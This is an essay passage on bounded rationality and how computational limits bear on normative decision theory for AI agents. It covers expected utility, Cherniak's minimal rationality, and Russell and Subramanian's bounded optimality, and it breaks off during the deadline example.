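# Computational limits and rational choice: what bounded rationality changes for how AI agents should decide

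## The standard of perfect rationality and why no real machine can meet it

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose, and ought to choose, with limited time, memory and information. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, introduced the term in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that the term now covers a wide range of theories that depart from an ideal of perfect rationality. A perfectly rational agent always chooses the act with the highest expected utility given its evidence, and spends no time or effort working out which act that is. No physical agent does this, but what that implies for how a machine ought to decide is much less obvious and depends on exactly what the ideal requires.

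### Expected utility

Normative decision theory is about how agents should choose when they don't know what their acts will lead to. It starts from the acts open to an agent and the outcomes those acts might have. A number, the utility, measures how much the agent prefers each outcome. The expected utility of an act A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome o weighted by its probability if the agent does A:

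EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calculates expected utility for a walker who can take an umbrella or leave it at home. The chance of rain is 0.6. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but encumbered whether or not it rains, which has a utility of 5. Without it, the walker either gets wet (0) or walks dry with free hands (10). Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. If being dry and encumbered is worth 4, getting wet 2 and walking dry with free hands 8, the outcomes rank the same, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

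The best-known argument for maximizing this quantity is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles, and its rankings never run in a circle. Suppose also that for any three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good to the agent as the middle one, and that mixing a third gamble equally into two others never reverses the agent's preference between them. Then there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

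The theorem is about the consistency of preferences. Nothing in it concerns the work of finding out which gamble is better, and Simon thought this omission was precisely what was wrong with the theory of rational choice. (The theory has other critics, whose worries about infinite value or aversion to risk have nothing to do with computation.)

### Evidence and logical omniscience

The formula needs probabilities, which decision theorists often read as credences, or degrees of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out the rules for coherent credences. Given a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true, each possibility gets a credence of zero or more, the credences sum to 1, and the credence in any proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it holds. An agent who breaks these rules can accept bets that together guarantee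 a loss. For example, someone with a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation would pay $75 for a bet that wins $100 if the proposition is true and $30 for a bet that wins $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent spends $105 to receive $100 and loses $5.

The standard rule for updating credences on new evidence is conditionalization. The agent sets its credence in every possibility the evidence excludes to zero, multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again, and then recalculates its credence in each proposition. Suppose the walker's 0.6 for rain consisted of 0.5 for rain after a dark morning and 0.1 for rain after a clear one, and the 0.4 for no rain consisted of 0.1 and 0.3. If the morning turns out clear, the two dark-morning credences drop to zero, and the clear-morning credences scale up from 0.1 to 0.25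 for rain and from 0.3 to 0.75 for no rain. With the original utilities, leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 7.5, compared with 5 for taking it, so the walker should leave it.

This imposes a very strong requirement called logical omniscience, which means believing every logical consequence of what one believes. A logical truth holds in every possibility on the list, so the agent's credence in it must be 1. If one proposition entails another, the second holds wherever the first does, so the agent must be at least as confident of the second. An agent who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore also be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet.

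In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective probability, pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox but could not show it. To get around the problem, the statistician I. J. Good later proposed that the bettor imagine an accomplice who knows the digit and won't reveal it, since one can be coherently uncertain about what an accomplice knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this changes the subject of the uncertainty from the digit to the accomplice.

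### Why faster hardware does not close the gap

A computer can do all of these sums immediately when the list of possibilities is short, but each added yes-or-no variable doubles the list. Ten variables have 1,024 combinations of values, thirty have more than a billion, and sixty have more than the age of the universe in seconds. A machine that checks every combination must therefore run twice as fast to handle one more variable in the same time.

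In the 1980s, AI researchers found a partial remedy, the Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the few variables it directly depends on, and each variable has a small table of probabilities. If each of thirty variables depends on at most three others, 240 numbers are enough to specify the credences for all the billion combinations. This solves the storage problem, but answering a question can still take too much computation. To find the probability of a disease given some symptoms, a program has to sum over the possible values of everything it has not observed. Good algorithms avoid much of this work when the network has a convenient shape, but no known algorithm avoids it for every network. Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) point out in *Computational rationality* that inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard.

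That term comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by how the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, computer scientists usually count a problem as feasible if the steps grow like a fixed power of the input size, such as n² or n³, and as intractable if they grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ. The class NP contains the problems for which a machine can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to require an exhaustive search. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most experts think none exists, but nobody has proved it. So the claim that machines can't do exact probabilistic inference in general rests on a widely held conjecture.

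Logical omniscience faces a stricter limit. In the 1930s, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is logically valid. This result doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, and it holds no matter how fast the machine is or how much memory it has.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, the input of a given size that takes longest to solve, so it does not show that a given machine will fail at the problems it actually faces. Checking whether a set of statements in propositional logic can all be true together is NP-hard, yet some programs do it quickly on average, or for large families of the instances that come up in practice. Some NP-hard optimization problems also have fast approximate methods that guarantee an answer within a fixed factor of the best one. Still, NP-hardness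 gives a strong reason to doubt that any single procedure is both fast and exactly right on every instance.

Gershman and colleagues conclude that designers should use approximations that exploit the structure of real problems. One common method is to sample possible situations at random, which gives an estimate that improves the longer the program runs. A person or a program then has to decide how long that should be. In their example, a driver sees a traffic jam ahead and has a few seconds to decide whether to take the last exit for miles. The driver has to choose a road, and also how far ahead to think before choosing.

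### Simon's alternative

Simon argued in 1955 that economists should replace the all-seeing "economic man" with an account of behavior that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have in the environments where they live. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which the agent decides what counts as good enough, looks at options as they come up, and takes the first one that qualifies. Someone selling a house this way sets a price and accepts the first offer above it, without needing a probability for every offer that might arrive later. But the seller still has to choose the price. Finding the one that maximizes expected proceeds is the original calculation in another form, and if the seller guesses instead, the result is only as good as the guess. Rules of thumb in Simon's spirit nevertheless dominated much of AI until the late 1980s, when demanding applications such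 as medical diagnosis helped bring probability back.

### When the other side is also choosing

The examples so far, about the weather and a digit, involved only one agent. When the outcome also depends on what another agent does, the standard tool is the Nash equilibrium. This is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The most familiar example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

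| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for Row either way, and the same is true for Column, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. They then get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they played repeatedly and took turns exploiting each other, each would average 2.5, which is more than 1 but less than the 3 from steady cooperation.

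*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) cites the arms race as one of the most prominent examples. Both countries would be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm alone.

### The question for bounded agents

Jesse Clifton wrote this research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between advanced AI systems. The agenda is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton worries that such systems, or people using them, could fail to cooperate and cause enormous harm. Machines may be able to do things in a negotiation that humans mostly can't, such as rewriting themselves, making binding commitments that others can verify, or modelling their counterparts in detail.

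In the agenda, Clifton therefore asks what computational boundedness implies for normative decision theory, especially for interactions among transformative AI systems. A computationally bounded agent has finite time, memory and processing speed, and thinking uses some of these limited resources. Clifton compares it with the ideal Bayesian agent, which has credences over all hypotheses, conditionalizes on its evidence and maximizes expected utility, and names two difficulties.

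Bounded agents are not logically omniscient, so they face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what they know but that they have not computed. This becomes pressing when the players in a game are programs that can read each other's source code, because a program's output is a logical fact about its code, and a player with limited time may not be able to work it out.

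The other is that bounded agents cannot consider every hypothesis, so the set they do consider may leave out the truth. Clifton calls this model misspecification. Conditionalization can't fix it, because it only moves credence among hypotheses already in the set. One response is to make the set enormous. Solomonoff induction considers every hypothesis that a certain broad class of computer programs can generate, but no machine can carry it out exactly, and even its computable approximations are intractable. Another response is to begin with an incomplete set and have a rule for adding to it. Clifton favored this approach, but knew of no decision theory for an agent that might revise its own set of hypotheses. This gap matters most for commitment, where an agent irrevocably binds itself to a future act or policy, because an agent that suspects its model is wrong has reason to hesitate before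 doing so.

Clifton also concedes that formal tools of this kind may be of little use for understanding the AI systems people actually build, especially black-box machine learning systems.

### Describing choices and judging them

Clifton asks how bounded agents ought to choose, which is a separate question from how they do choose. Evidence about one doesn't automatically settle the other. For instance, expected utility theory makes wrong predictions about people in many situations, but it may still be right about what those people should have done.

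The two can interact, however. In one game that Clifton mentions, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, say two thirds, wins. If the others guess at random, the average will be about 50 and the best answer about 33. If everyone reasons that far, the best answer is 22, and so on down to the only Nash equilibrium, where everyone says 0. In experiments, people typically don't say 0. They seem to assume that the others reason fewer steps ahead than they do, and choose the best reply. A player who says 0 against them will probably lose, so this finding about how people behave changes what a sensible player should do.

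The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a third category, prescriptive advice for a particular kind of agent, and separates it from the normative standard by which we evaluate decisions. It gives the example of arithmetic, where the same axioms determine which sums are correct for children and adults, but a good teacher teaches the two groups differently. On this view, computational limits affect only the advice. Perfect rationality remains the standard, every bounded agent falls short of it, and some theorists have tried to measure by how much.

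Others think the limits change the standard itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists reject complete consistency as a norm for human beliefs because no human could check all of their beliefs for consistency. This argument relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", and anyone who accepts an unreachable ideal will deny that the principle applies here.

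Savage's example of betting on a digit of π makes a better argument against perfect rationality, because the agent can compute the digit but ends up poorer for doing so. Even an unattainable ideal should be worth approaching, but here approaching it is a mistake. A defender can reply that computing is an act with a cost, so expected utility theory, correctly applied, already advises against it. That seems right, but the agent must then work out whether the computation is worth its cost, and the theory treats this further computation as free. Christopher Cherniak's minimal rationality responds by requiring only some of the sound inferences that would serve an agent's goals, while Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's bounded optimality applies the standard to the agent's program instead of its individual acts.

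## Cherniak's truth-table argument: how much logic an agent must use

Cherniak, a philosopher, developed minimal rationality in the 1980s to answer colleagues who treated the rational agent as a perfect logician. W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, for example, held that anyone interpreting another person must assume that the person's beliefs are consistent, apart from confusions the person would correct. Cherniak asked how much computation this consistency would take, even for simple beliefs and an unrealistically fast machine.

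### The calculation

The simplest way to test beliefs for consistency is a truth table. It has one line for each combination of true and false values that the beliefs' basic propositions can take. If at least one line makes all the beliefs true, they are consistent. Here is the table for three beliefs about a match and some gasoline.

| Match is lit | Gasoline ignites | "If the match is lit, the gasoline ignites" | "The match is lit" | "The gasoline does not ignite" |
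|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | false | true |

At least one of the three beliefs is false on every line of the truth table, so they are inconsistent. A table for two basic propositions has four lines, and each further proposition doubles that number.

Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, gives this job to an ideal computer that checks a whole line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If a proton is 10⁻¹³ cm wide, that takes about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the computer checks about 3 × 10²³ lines a second. Cherniak lets it run for 20 billion years, a generous figure for the age of the universe, and it gets through a little under 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A table for 137 propositions has 1.7 × 10⁴¹ lines, so the computer just finishes it. A table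 for 138 has 3.5 × 10⁴¹, which is too many. (With today's estimate of 13.8 billion years, the computer already fails at 137.)

A machine 1,000 times faster could handle only ten more propositions, since ten doublings multiply the table's length by 1,024. To handle 274 propositions instead of 137, the machine would have to be 2¹³⁷ times as fast. Adding more machines doesn't help much. Course slides from the University of Washington describe packing the visible universe with computers the size of a neutron, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and running them for 10 billion years. They would perform about 10¹⁵⁵ operations, enough for about 514 propositions at one line per operation.

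People have far more beliefs than this. Cherniak roughly estimated that an adult mind contains 100,000 items each for words and concepts, general knowledge, and goals. For personal memories, he supposed that someone learns one new thing every minute of a 70-year life, subtracted a third for dreamless sleep, and assumed that the person forgets nine tenths of the rest. That leaves more than two million memories, and about 2.3 million items altogether. He admits it is hard to say where one belief stops and the next begins, but even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the truth table would still be too large to check.

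Propositional logic is the easy part, since a truth table always gives an answer eventually. In first-order logic, philosophers' ideal agent would have to do something that Church and Turing proved no algorithm can do. Cherniak was surprised to find no earlier discussion of this.

### Some inferences, but not all

Cherniak thought the idea of a rational agent was useful even if nobody can be perfectly consistent, because people rely on it all the time. Cherniak (1981) gives an example from a Sherlock Holmes story, in which one can predict what Holmes's opponent will do by assuming that the opponent wants to preserve a photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and believes that where there is smoke there is fire. The prediction requires the opponent to put these beliefs together, but not to know every theorem of arithmetic.

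Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, turns this into a set of requirements. To count as having certain beliefs and desires, an agent must attempt some of the actions that, according to those beliefs, would tend to satisfy those desires. Choosing such actions takes some logic, so there are two conditions on reasoning:

- The minimal inference condition requires an ability to make some, but not all, of the inferences from one's beliefs that are useful for choosing appropriate actions.
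- The minimal consistency condition requires an ability to eliminate some, but not all, of the inconsistencies that arise in one's beliefs.

"Not all" limits what the conditions demand. An agent that somehow made every useful inference would pass as well.

Cherniak concludes that an agent with beliefs must make some of the useful inferences from them, but need not make all of them. No human would have any beliefs if all were required, and if none were, we couldn't predict anything about what people would do from knowing what they believed.

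These conditions determine whether something is an agent with beliefs at all, which requires much less than choosing well. In one of Cherniak's examples, a man called Smith wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty and holds a lit match near it to see inside. He knows that flames ignite gasoline and that the match has a flame, and he does not want to die. Smith makes a terrible decision, but he still qualifies as an agent with beliefs.

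### Why people fail to connect what they know

Cherniak explains Smith's mistake by the structure of human memory. A person can actively think about only a few things at once. Psychologists usually estimate the limit at about six meaningful units. Everything else the person knows is in long-term memory, and they can't use it as a premise until they recall it. Smith was looking for a source of light, so he recalled that matches give light. He didn't recall that a flame ignites gasoline, because that fact belonged to another topic.

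The same thing can happen to experts. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. But they didn't consider that molds might release an antibacterial substance, apparently because they thought of the spots as a practical nuisance in the laboratory and of bacterial growth as a matter of theory.

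Cherniak infers that we should hold the beliefs someone is actively considering to a higher standard than the rest. Someone who proves that a = b on one page and b = c on another may fail to notice that a = c. If the same person has both equations in mind and still denies that a = c, we start to doubt that they understood the question. The psychologist W. J. McGuire reported a related effect, in which just asking people to state logically related beliefs made those beliefs more consistent. According to Cherniak, any creature with this kind of memory needs the higher standard for active beliefs, because inconsistencies accumulate unnoticed among stored beliefs and the creature can remove them only by recalling the beliefs involved.

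Recall also has to be selective. Searching all of memory before every decision would take too long, and picking beliefs at random would rarely turn up a useful one. An agent can instead group its beliefs by subject and search only the relevant group. Each search is slow if the groups are too large, and the agent will often look in the wrong group if they are too small. Any choice of size will leave some useful connections unnoticed, so even an agent with a well-organized memory will make some mistakes like Smith's.

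### Why a complete logic can be the wrong one to use

A logic is sound if it proves only what follows from the premises, and complete if it can prove everything that follows. Whether a rational agent should prefer a sound and complete logic to a method that makes mistakes depends on how long the logic takes to use.

Suppose a correct answer is worth 100 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each minute of delay subtracts 2 points. A procedure that is always right but takes 30 minutes scores 100 − 60 = 40 points. A rule of thumb that takes one minute and is right nine times out of ten scores an average of 90 − 2 = 88. The slow procedure does better only if each minute of delay subtracts less than about a third of a point. So the agent should use the rule of thumb unless it has plenty of time, even though the logical facts are the same however long it has.

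Cherniak calls methods like the one-minute rule "quick and dirty", meaning that they take little computation but are formally incorrect or incomplete. He claims that people have to use these methods and accept their unreliability, because otherwise they would be paralyzed.

Contradictions give a finite agent a further reason not to apply a complete logic to everything it believes. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. From "it is raining" it follows that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. Add "it is not raining", and it follows that the moon is made of cheese. An agent with millions of beliefs almost certainly has a contradiction somewhere, so it could in principle derive anything. A perfect reasoner would find the contradiction and repair it, but a finite one might act on an absurd conclusion first. Cherniak points out that dividing memory into compartments,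 which led to Smith's death, also limits this damage by keeping one bad belief from affecting the rest.

It can even be reasonable to hold beliefs one knows are inconsistent. An author may stand by every sentence in a book but admit in the preface that the book probably contains mistakes. These beliefs can't all be true. Cherniak observes that this seems absurd for a one-sentence book and sensible for a very long one. If a book makes 1,000 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000, so it would be foolish to leave out the admission.

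This example is weaker evidence against ideal rationality than it looks, though. An ideal Bayesian agent can coherently have a credence of 0.99 in each claim and a tiny credence that all of them are true. The example counts against requiring an agent's full set of outright beliefs to be consistent, but not against requiring its credences to be coherent. Only the argument from computation applies to both requirements.

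An agent that must save effort also has to choose what to think about next. Collecting every available fact or drawing every possible conclusion would use up a lifetime, and most of the results would be useless. But the agent can't study the value of every possible inquiry before starting one, because that study is itself an inquiry, which would need its own study first, and so on without end. Cherniak suggests that natural selection stopped this regress in humans by making us undertake some inquiries automatically. A machine's designer would have to build in something similar.

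### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The truth-table calculation shows that one method of checking consistency is hopeless, but nobody has to use that method. The search can stop at the first line that makes every belief true. If someone has 138 unrelated beliefs, such as that Paris is in France and that copper conducts electricity, they are all true on the line where every basic proposition is true, so a search that starts there ends immediately. An exhaustive search has to go through the full table only when no line makes every belief true.

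Even then there are often shortcuts. Suppose someone believes the first of 1,000 propositions, believes that each one implies the next, and denies the last. The truth table has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ lines, but following the chain of implications exposes the contradiction in about 1,000 steps.

Programs called satisfiability solvers exploit this kind of structure. A typical modern solver guesses that some proposition is true, works out everything that follows, and continues until it succeeds or reaches a contradiction. If it reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it, records a rule against that combination, and backs up. One such rule can eliminate an enormous number of lines. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs and software, sometimes with millions of variables, and the solvers remain sound and complete. So we can't use Cherniak's figure of 138 to estimate how many beliefs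 a real machine can check.

But hard cases remain, and some look easy. Take the claim that 21 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 20 holes. Anyone who can count sees that this is impossible. In propositional logic, the claim takes 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for problems of this form, the number of steps in the kind of proof standard solvers rely on grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Programmers can get around this by giving a solver a way to count, but other problems will still be too hard for it.

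Cherniak knew that worst cases can be misleading. He cites Stephen Smale's proof that hard instances are, in a certain sense, rare for the simplex algorithm, a standard method for allocating resources under constraints. But he worried about how anyone could know that the instances an agent will meet are easy. He quotes Richard Karp, a computer scientist who studied this problem, asking, "How do you choose the probability distributions?" Karp and a colleague had recently analyzed some new algorithms mathematically, but still felt obliged to end their paper by running the method on six examples.

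Heuristics, like complete procedures, have a problem. A proof of completeness holds for every input, but "right nine times out of ten" means nothing until someone specifies the set of problems, which depends on the agent's goals and environment. Cherniak thought we might never be able to specify that set for a program as large and messy as the human mind. If so, we have good reason to think that people must use quick and dirty methods, but much less reason to think that the methods they use are good.

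The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the truth table first suggests. Exact logic is often feasible, and an agent should use it when it is. But a finite agent has no guarantee, before it starts, that exact logic will be feasible for the next problem, so it needs a way to decide when to give up.

### Which inferences?

Critics have also complained that "some, but not all" is too vague. If the phrase is read literally, an agent could meet the requirement by drawing a single useful conclusion in its life. Cherniak expected psychological research to supplement the phrase by showing which inferences a given kind of creature finds easy and which it finds hard, so that an observer could predict which ones it would make.

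He also thought that almost nothing about this ordering holds for all possible agents. Cherniak (1981) argues that every agent must be able to make some inferences, but that for any particular inference there could be an agent unable to make it. Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, objects that this allows a creature whose ordering reverses the typical human one, so that it could do advanced logic but couldn't infer "A" from "A and B". He argues that no creature able to grasp theories could be like this, because it must have the concept of "and", along with the usual rules for using it. He does not try to prove that every rational creature must be able to grasp theories, so his conclusion applies only to those that can.

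The pigeonhole example partly supports Cherniak. A solver can handle problems with millions of variables that no human could solve, yet fail on one that a child finds obvious, so the order of difficulty does differ between reasoners. But the solver can easily infer A from "A and B", and it is hard to imagine a useful reasoner that couldn't. Evnine may be right about a small core of logic, but that would not affect Cherniak's claim that no finite agent can do all of logic.

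In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek tries to make the boundary precise. He starts from the idea that a minimally rational agent believes the direct consequences of its beliefs but may miss remote ones. Someone who believes that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs needn't believe that it holds 156 eggs, because they may not have done the multiplication. But long proofs consist of short steps. If an agent believes every direct consequence of its beliefs, it also believes the direct consequences of those consequences, and so on, so the requirement could again amount to logical omniscience.

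Hoek's solution is to count only steps that take no effort, since even small efforts add up over many steps. His main example is going from "tigers and zebras are striped" to "tigers are striped". This hardly seems like an inference, since anyone who believes the whole already believes the part.

This conflicts with a common theory of belief, on which the content of a belief is just the set of possible situations where it is true. Suppose P implies Q. Then P is true in exactly the same situations as "P and Q", so on this theory believing P is the same as believing "P and Q". If the agent also believes each part of any conjunction it believes, it believes Q. The same reasoning applies to every consequence of each of its beliefs, so the agent believes them all, including that the box holds 156 eggs.

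Theories that treat beliefs as sentences avoid this, but Hoek finds their boundaries arbitrary. They leave unclear, for instance, whether getting from "A or B" to "B or A" counts as direct. They also don't easily explain ordinary inferences such as the one from "it's 8:30 pm" to "it's evening", which follows no simple rule about the form of the sentences. He proposes instead that beliefs are answers to questions and are connected by how those questions relate to each other. On this view, someone can miss a consequence because they lack the concepts to ask the relevant question, because the question is too big to handle, or because they don't know which question would help. William III of England, for example, believed he could avoid war with France but had no belief about avoiding nuclear war, because he lacked the concept.

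Hoek says that this gives a sharp line between minimal rationality and irrationality. If it does, that would answer the complaint about vagueness, but it leaves open how much an agent ought to compute. The microbiologists who missed penicillin may have been minimally rational by his standard. They needed to ask whether the molds were killing the bacteria, so Cherniak's problem of choosing which inquiry to pursue remains.

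### Does an unreachable standard still apply?

Some philosophers, such as Jennifer Carr in *Why Ideal Epistemology?* (2022), accept these points about human limits and still defend perfect rationality as a standard. Carr describes ideal epistemology as the study of rational belief setting aside human cognitive limits, and non-ideal epistemology as the study of norms that most people can satisfy most of the time. We can call a set of beliefs defective because it contains a contradiction without blaming the person who failed to find it or telling them to spend a long time searching for it.

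An unreachable ideal can also be useful for comparing agents who fall short of it. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel measures how far an agent's credences are from coherence and argues that moving closer in the right way brings some of the benefits of full coherence. The agent in the earlier betting example, with credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation, would pay $105 for two bets that together return $100. If it lowers the 0.30 to 0.27, it still isn't coherent, but its guaranteed loss falls from $5 to $2.

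The agent could also become perfectly coherent in the wrong way, by changing its credences to 0.05 and 0.95. This removes the guaranteed loss, but if the evidence strongly favors the proposition, the agent will make much worse bets than before. Similarly, someone who finds two contradictory beliefs can restore consistency by giving up the true one. An agent that pursues coherence can therefore make its credences worse in other ways.

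Theorists of bounded rationality, such as David Thorstad, want norms that suit agents with limits. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is not enough to establish their view, because defenders of ideal norms can accept the principle for advice but deny that it applies to evaluation. For example, we can evaluate a bridge that collapses as a bad bridge even if its builders could not have made a better one.

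The principle that "ought" implies "can" also leaves open which beliefs an agent should check for contradictions. A person with 2.3 million beliefs has about 2.6 trillion pairs to check. At one pair a second, this would take more than 80,000 years and would still miss contradictions that need three beliefs together. The principle therefore rules out a duty to check every pair. But a person can check any particular pair in a second, so the principle doesn't determine which few thousand to check. To choose them, the agent needs to know which checks are worth the time.

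Cherniak has a better argument for this purpose, which resembles Savage's about the digit of π. He says that a normal human would be unwise even to attempt an exhaustive search when the effort has other valuable uses. Suppose a traveler could make all her beliefs consistent in an afternoon, but would miss the last train home. Spending the afternoon this way would be a worse decision, even though it would improve her beliefs by the ideal standard.

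I think most of the disagreement disappears once these two things are separate.

Carr and Staffel evaluate states of belief, which can be closer to or further from coherence regardless of how much effort it would take to improve them. Thorstad, in *Inquiry under Bounds* (2024), asks how agents with limits should inquire, and the effort involved is part of what makes their choices good or bad. Both sides can agree that Smith reasoned badly, because he missed an easy inference on which his life depended. They can also agree that someone who fails to notice a remote theorem has incomplete beliefs but has done nothing foolish.

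The remaining dispute is over which evaluation deserves the name "rational". For someone building a machine, this matters less than whether the standard can guide the design. A builder can't use a measure of incoherence to decide whether the machine should spend its next second reducing that incoherence or acting. Cherniak's conditions don't settle that choice either, because they only set a minimum. Two machines can both meet them while one makes far better decisions than the other on the same hardware.

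## Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter: judging programs instead of acts

A builder choosing between two programs for the same hardware can score each one by how well it does over its whole working life. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) turns this idea into a standard of rationality. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian thought AI had a gap between theory and practice. Theorists proved things about agents with unlimited time to think, but these proofs gave little help to engineers, who built their systems by trial and error. They wanted a property that designers could prove a real machine had, and that would make the machine worth having.

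### Four standards for a chess program

They compare four candidates, and a chess program is a convenient way to see how these differ.

Perfect rationality requires the move with the highest expected utility at every instant, including those when a real program would still be thinking.

A program has calculative rationality if it eventually returns the move that would have been rational when it started thinking. A program that searches every line of play to the end of the game meets this standard, even though it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Russell and Subramanian say that AI researchers had mostly aimed at this standard and then used shortcuts and approximations to speed up their programs, with little theory to guide them.

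Metalevel rationality accounts for the time spent thinking. For each decision, the program has to find the best combination of computations and move, where the computations must select the move. I. J. Good had called something like this "type II" rationality. A program that met the standard would examine exactly the lines of play that lead to the best choice it could reach before its time ran out. But working out which lines to examine is also a computation, and often a harder one than choosing the move. Designers can approximate the standard with rough estimates of a computation's value, but there is no reason to suppose the approximations are optimal.

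An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well, in expectation, as any other program its machine can run in its environment. Its individual decisions need not be optimal. A bounded-optimal chess program may play a poor move in an obscure position, so long as no other program for that computer would score more points over the games it is likely to play. Russell and Subramanian defend judging programs on the grounds that a designer directly controls only the program, which generates both the computations and the moves.

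### The definition

In Russell and Subramanian's formal model, an agent and an environment interact in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives a percept and produces an action. An agent function f gives the action for every possible history of percepts, and that action can be "nothing" while the agent is still thinking.

The architecture M is the machine that runs the agent's program. In one time step it executes a limited number of instructions, updates the program's memory and puts out an action. Let L_M be the set of programs it can run. A program l running on M produces some agent function, written Agent(l, M), and the functions that M can produce in this way are the feasible ones:

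Feasible(M) = { f : f = Agent(l, M) for some l in L_M }

Feasibility is a stricter requirement than computability. A function is computable if some program eventually gives the right output. It is feasible on machine M if some program running on M gives that output at the right time.

To score an agent function, the designer chooses a utility U for whole histories of the environment. If the agent may face any of several environments E, with probability p(E), its value is the average:

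V(f) = Σ p(E) × U(the history that f produces in E)

A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest V among all functions whatsoever. A bounded-optimal agent has the program with the highest V among those in L_M:

l_opt = argmax V(Agent(l, M)), over all l in L_M

("Argmax" means whichever l makes the quantity largest.) The two definitions use the same utilities and probabilities and differ only in the set of options being maximized over.

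Tournament chess shows why this matters, because each player has a limited amount of time. A program that searches to the end of the game before moving would pick the best move in every position if it had enough time, but under tournament rules it runs out of time while still searching and loses. It therefore doesn't implement the perfectly rational function, which would produce a move in time. Russell and Subramanian claim that no program on an ordinary personal computer could play ideally.

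A best feasible program always exists, however. A computer with 8 megabytes of program memory has about 67 million bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so there are 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but the set is finite, so at least one program in it has the highest expected score. Bounded optimality therefore never requires more than the machine can do, unlike perfect rationality.

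The definition also doesn't restrict how the program works internally. The utility function is the designer's, and the program need not represent it. The program might work through a large table of rules, or do Bayesian calculations if they improve its results enough to justify the extra computation on that machine. The philosopher Thomas Icard explores when Bayesian calculations meet that condition in *Bayes, Bounds, and Rational Analysis* (2018).

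### Three procedures and a deadline

Russell and Subramanian prove their results for a very simple agent that faces a series of separate problems. For each problem, it can run ready-made decision procedures. Each procedure takes a known time and then recommends an action, and its quality is the average reward from following that recommendation. A program is a list of procedures to run in order. When time runs out, the agent takes the action recommended by the best procedure that has finished.

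Their example has three procedures, here called A, B and C. A has a quality of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, B has 0.5 and takes 5, and C has 0.7 and takes 7.

If the designer knows the deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time, which is A for a deadline of 4 seconds, B for 6 and C for 8. Running a quicker procedure first only wastes time. With 8 seconds, C alone scores 0.7, but A followed by C needs 9 seconds, so the agent is left with A's answer and scores 0.2.

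If there is no deadline but each second of running time subtracts a fixed amount c from the quality of the result, the best program is again the single procedure with the highest net value. In this example each procedure's quality is exactly a tenth of its running time, so a procedure that takes t seconds has a net value of (0.1 − c) × t. Procedure C is therefore best if c is less than 0.1, and none of the three is worth running if c is greater.

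Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 seconds, and the agent receives a signal when it arrives. The value of a program is the average, over those ten seconds, of the quality of the result the agent has available. A program that runs A and then B has a quality of 0 for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 for the next 5 and 0.5 for the last 3. Here are all seven programs that run their procedures in order of increasing quality.

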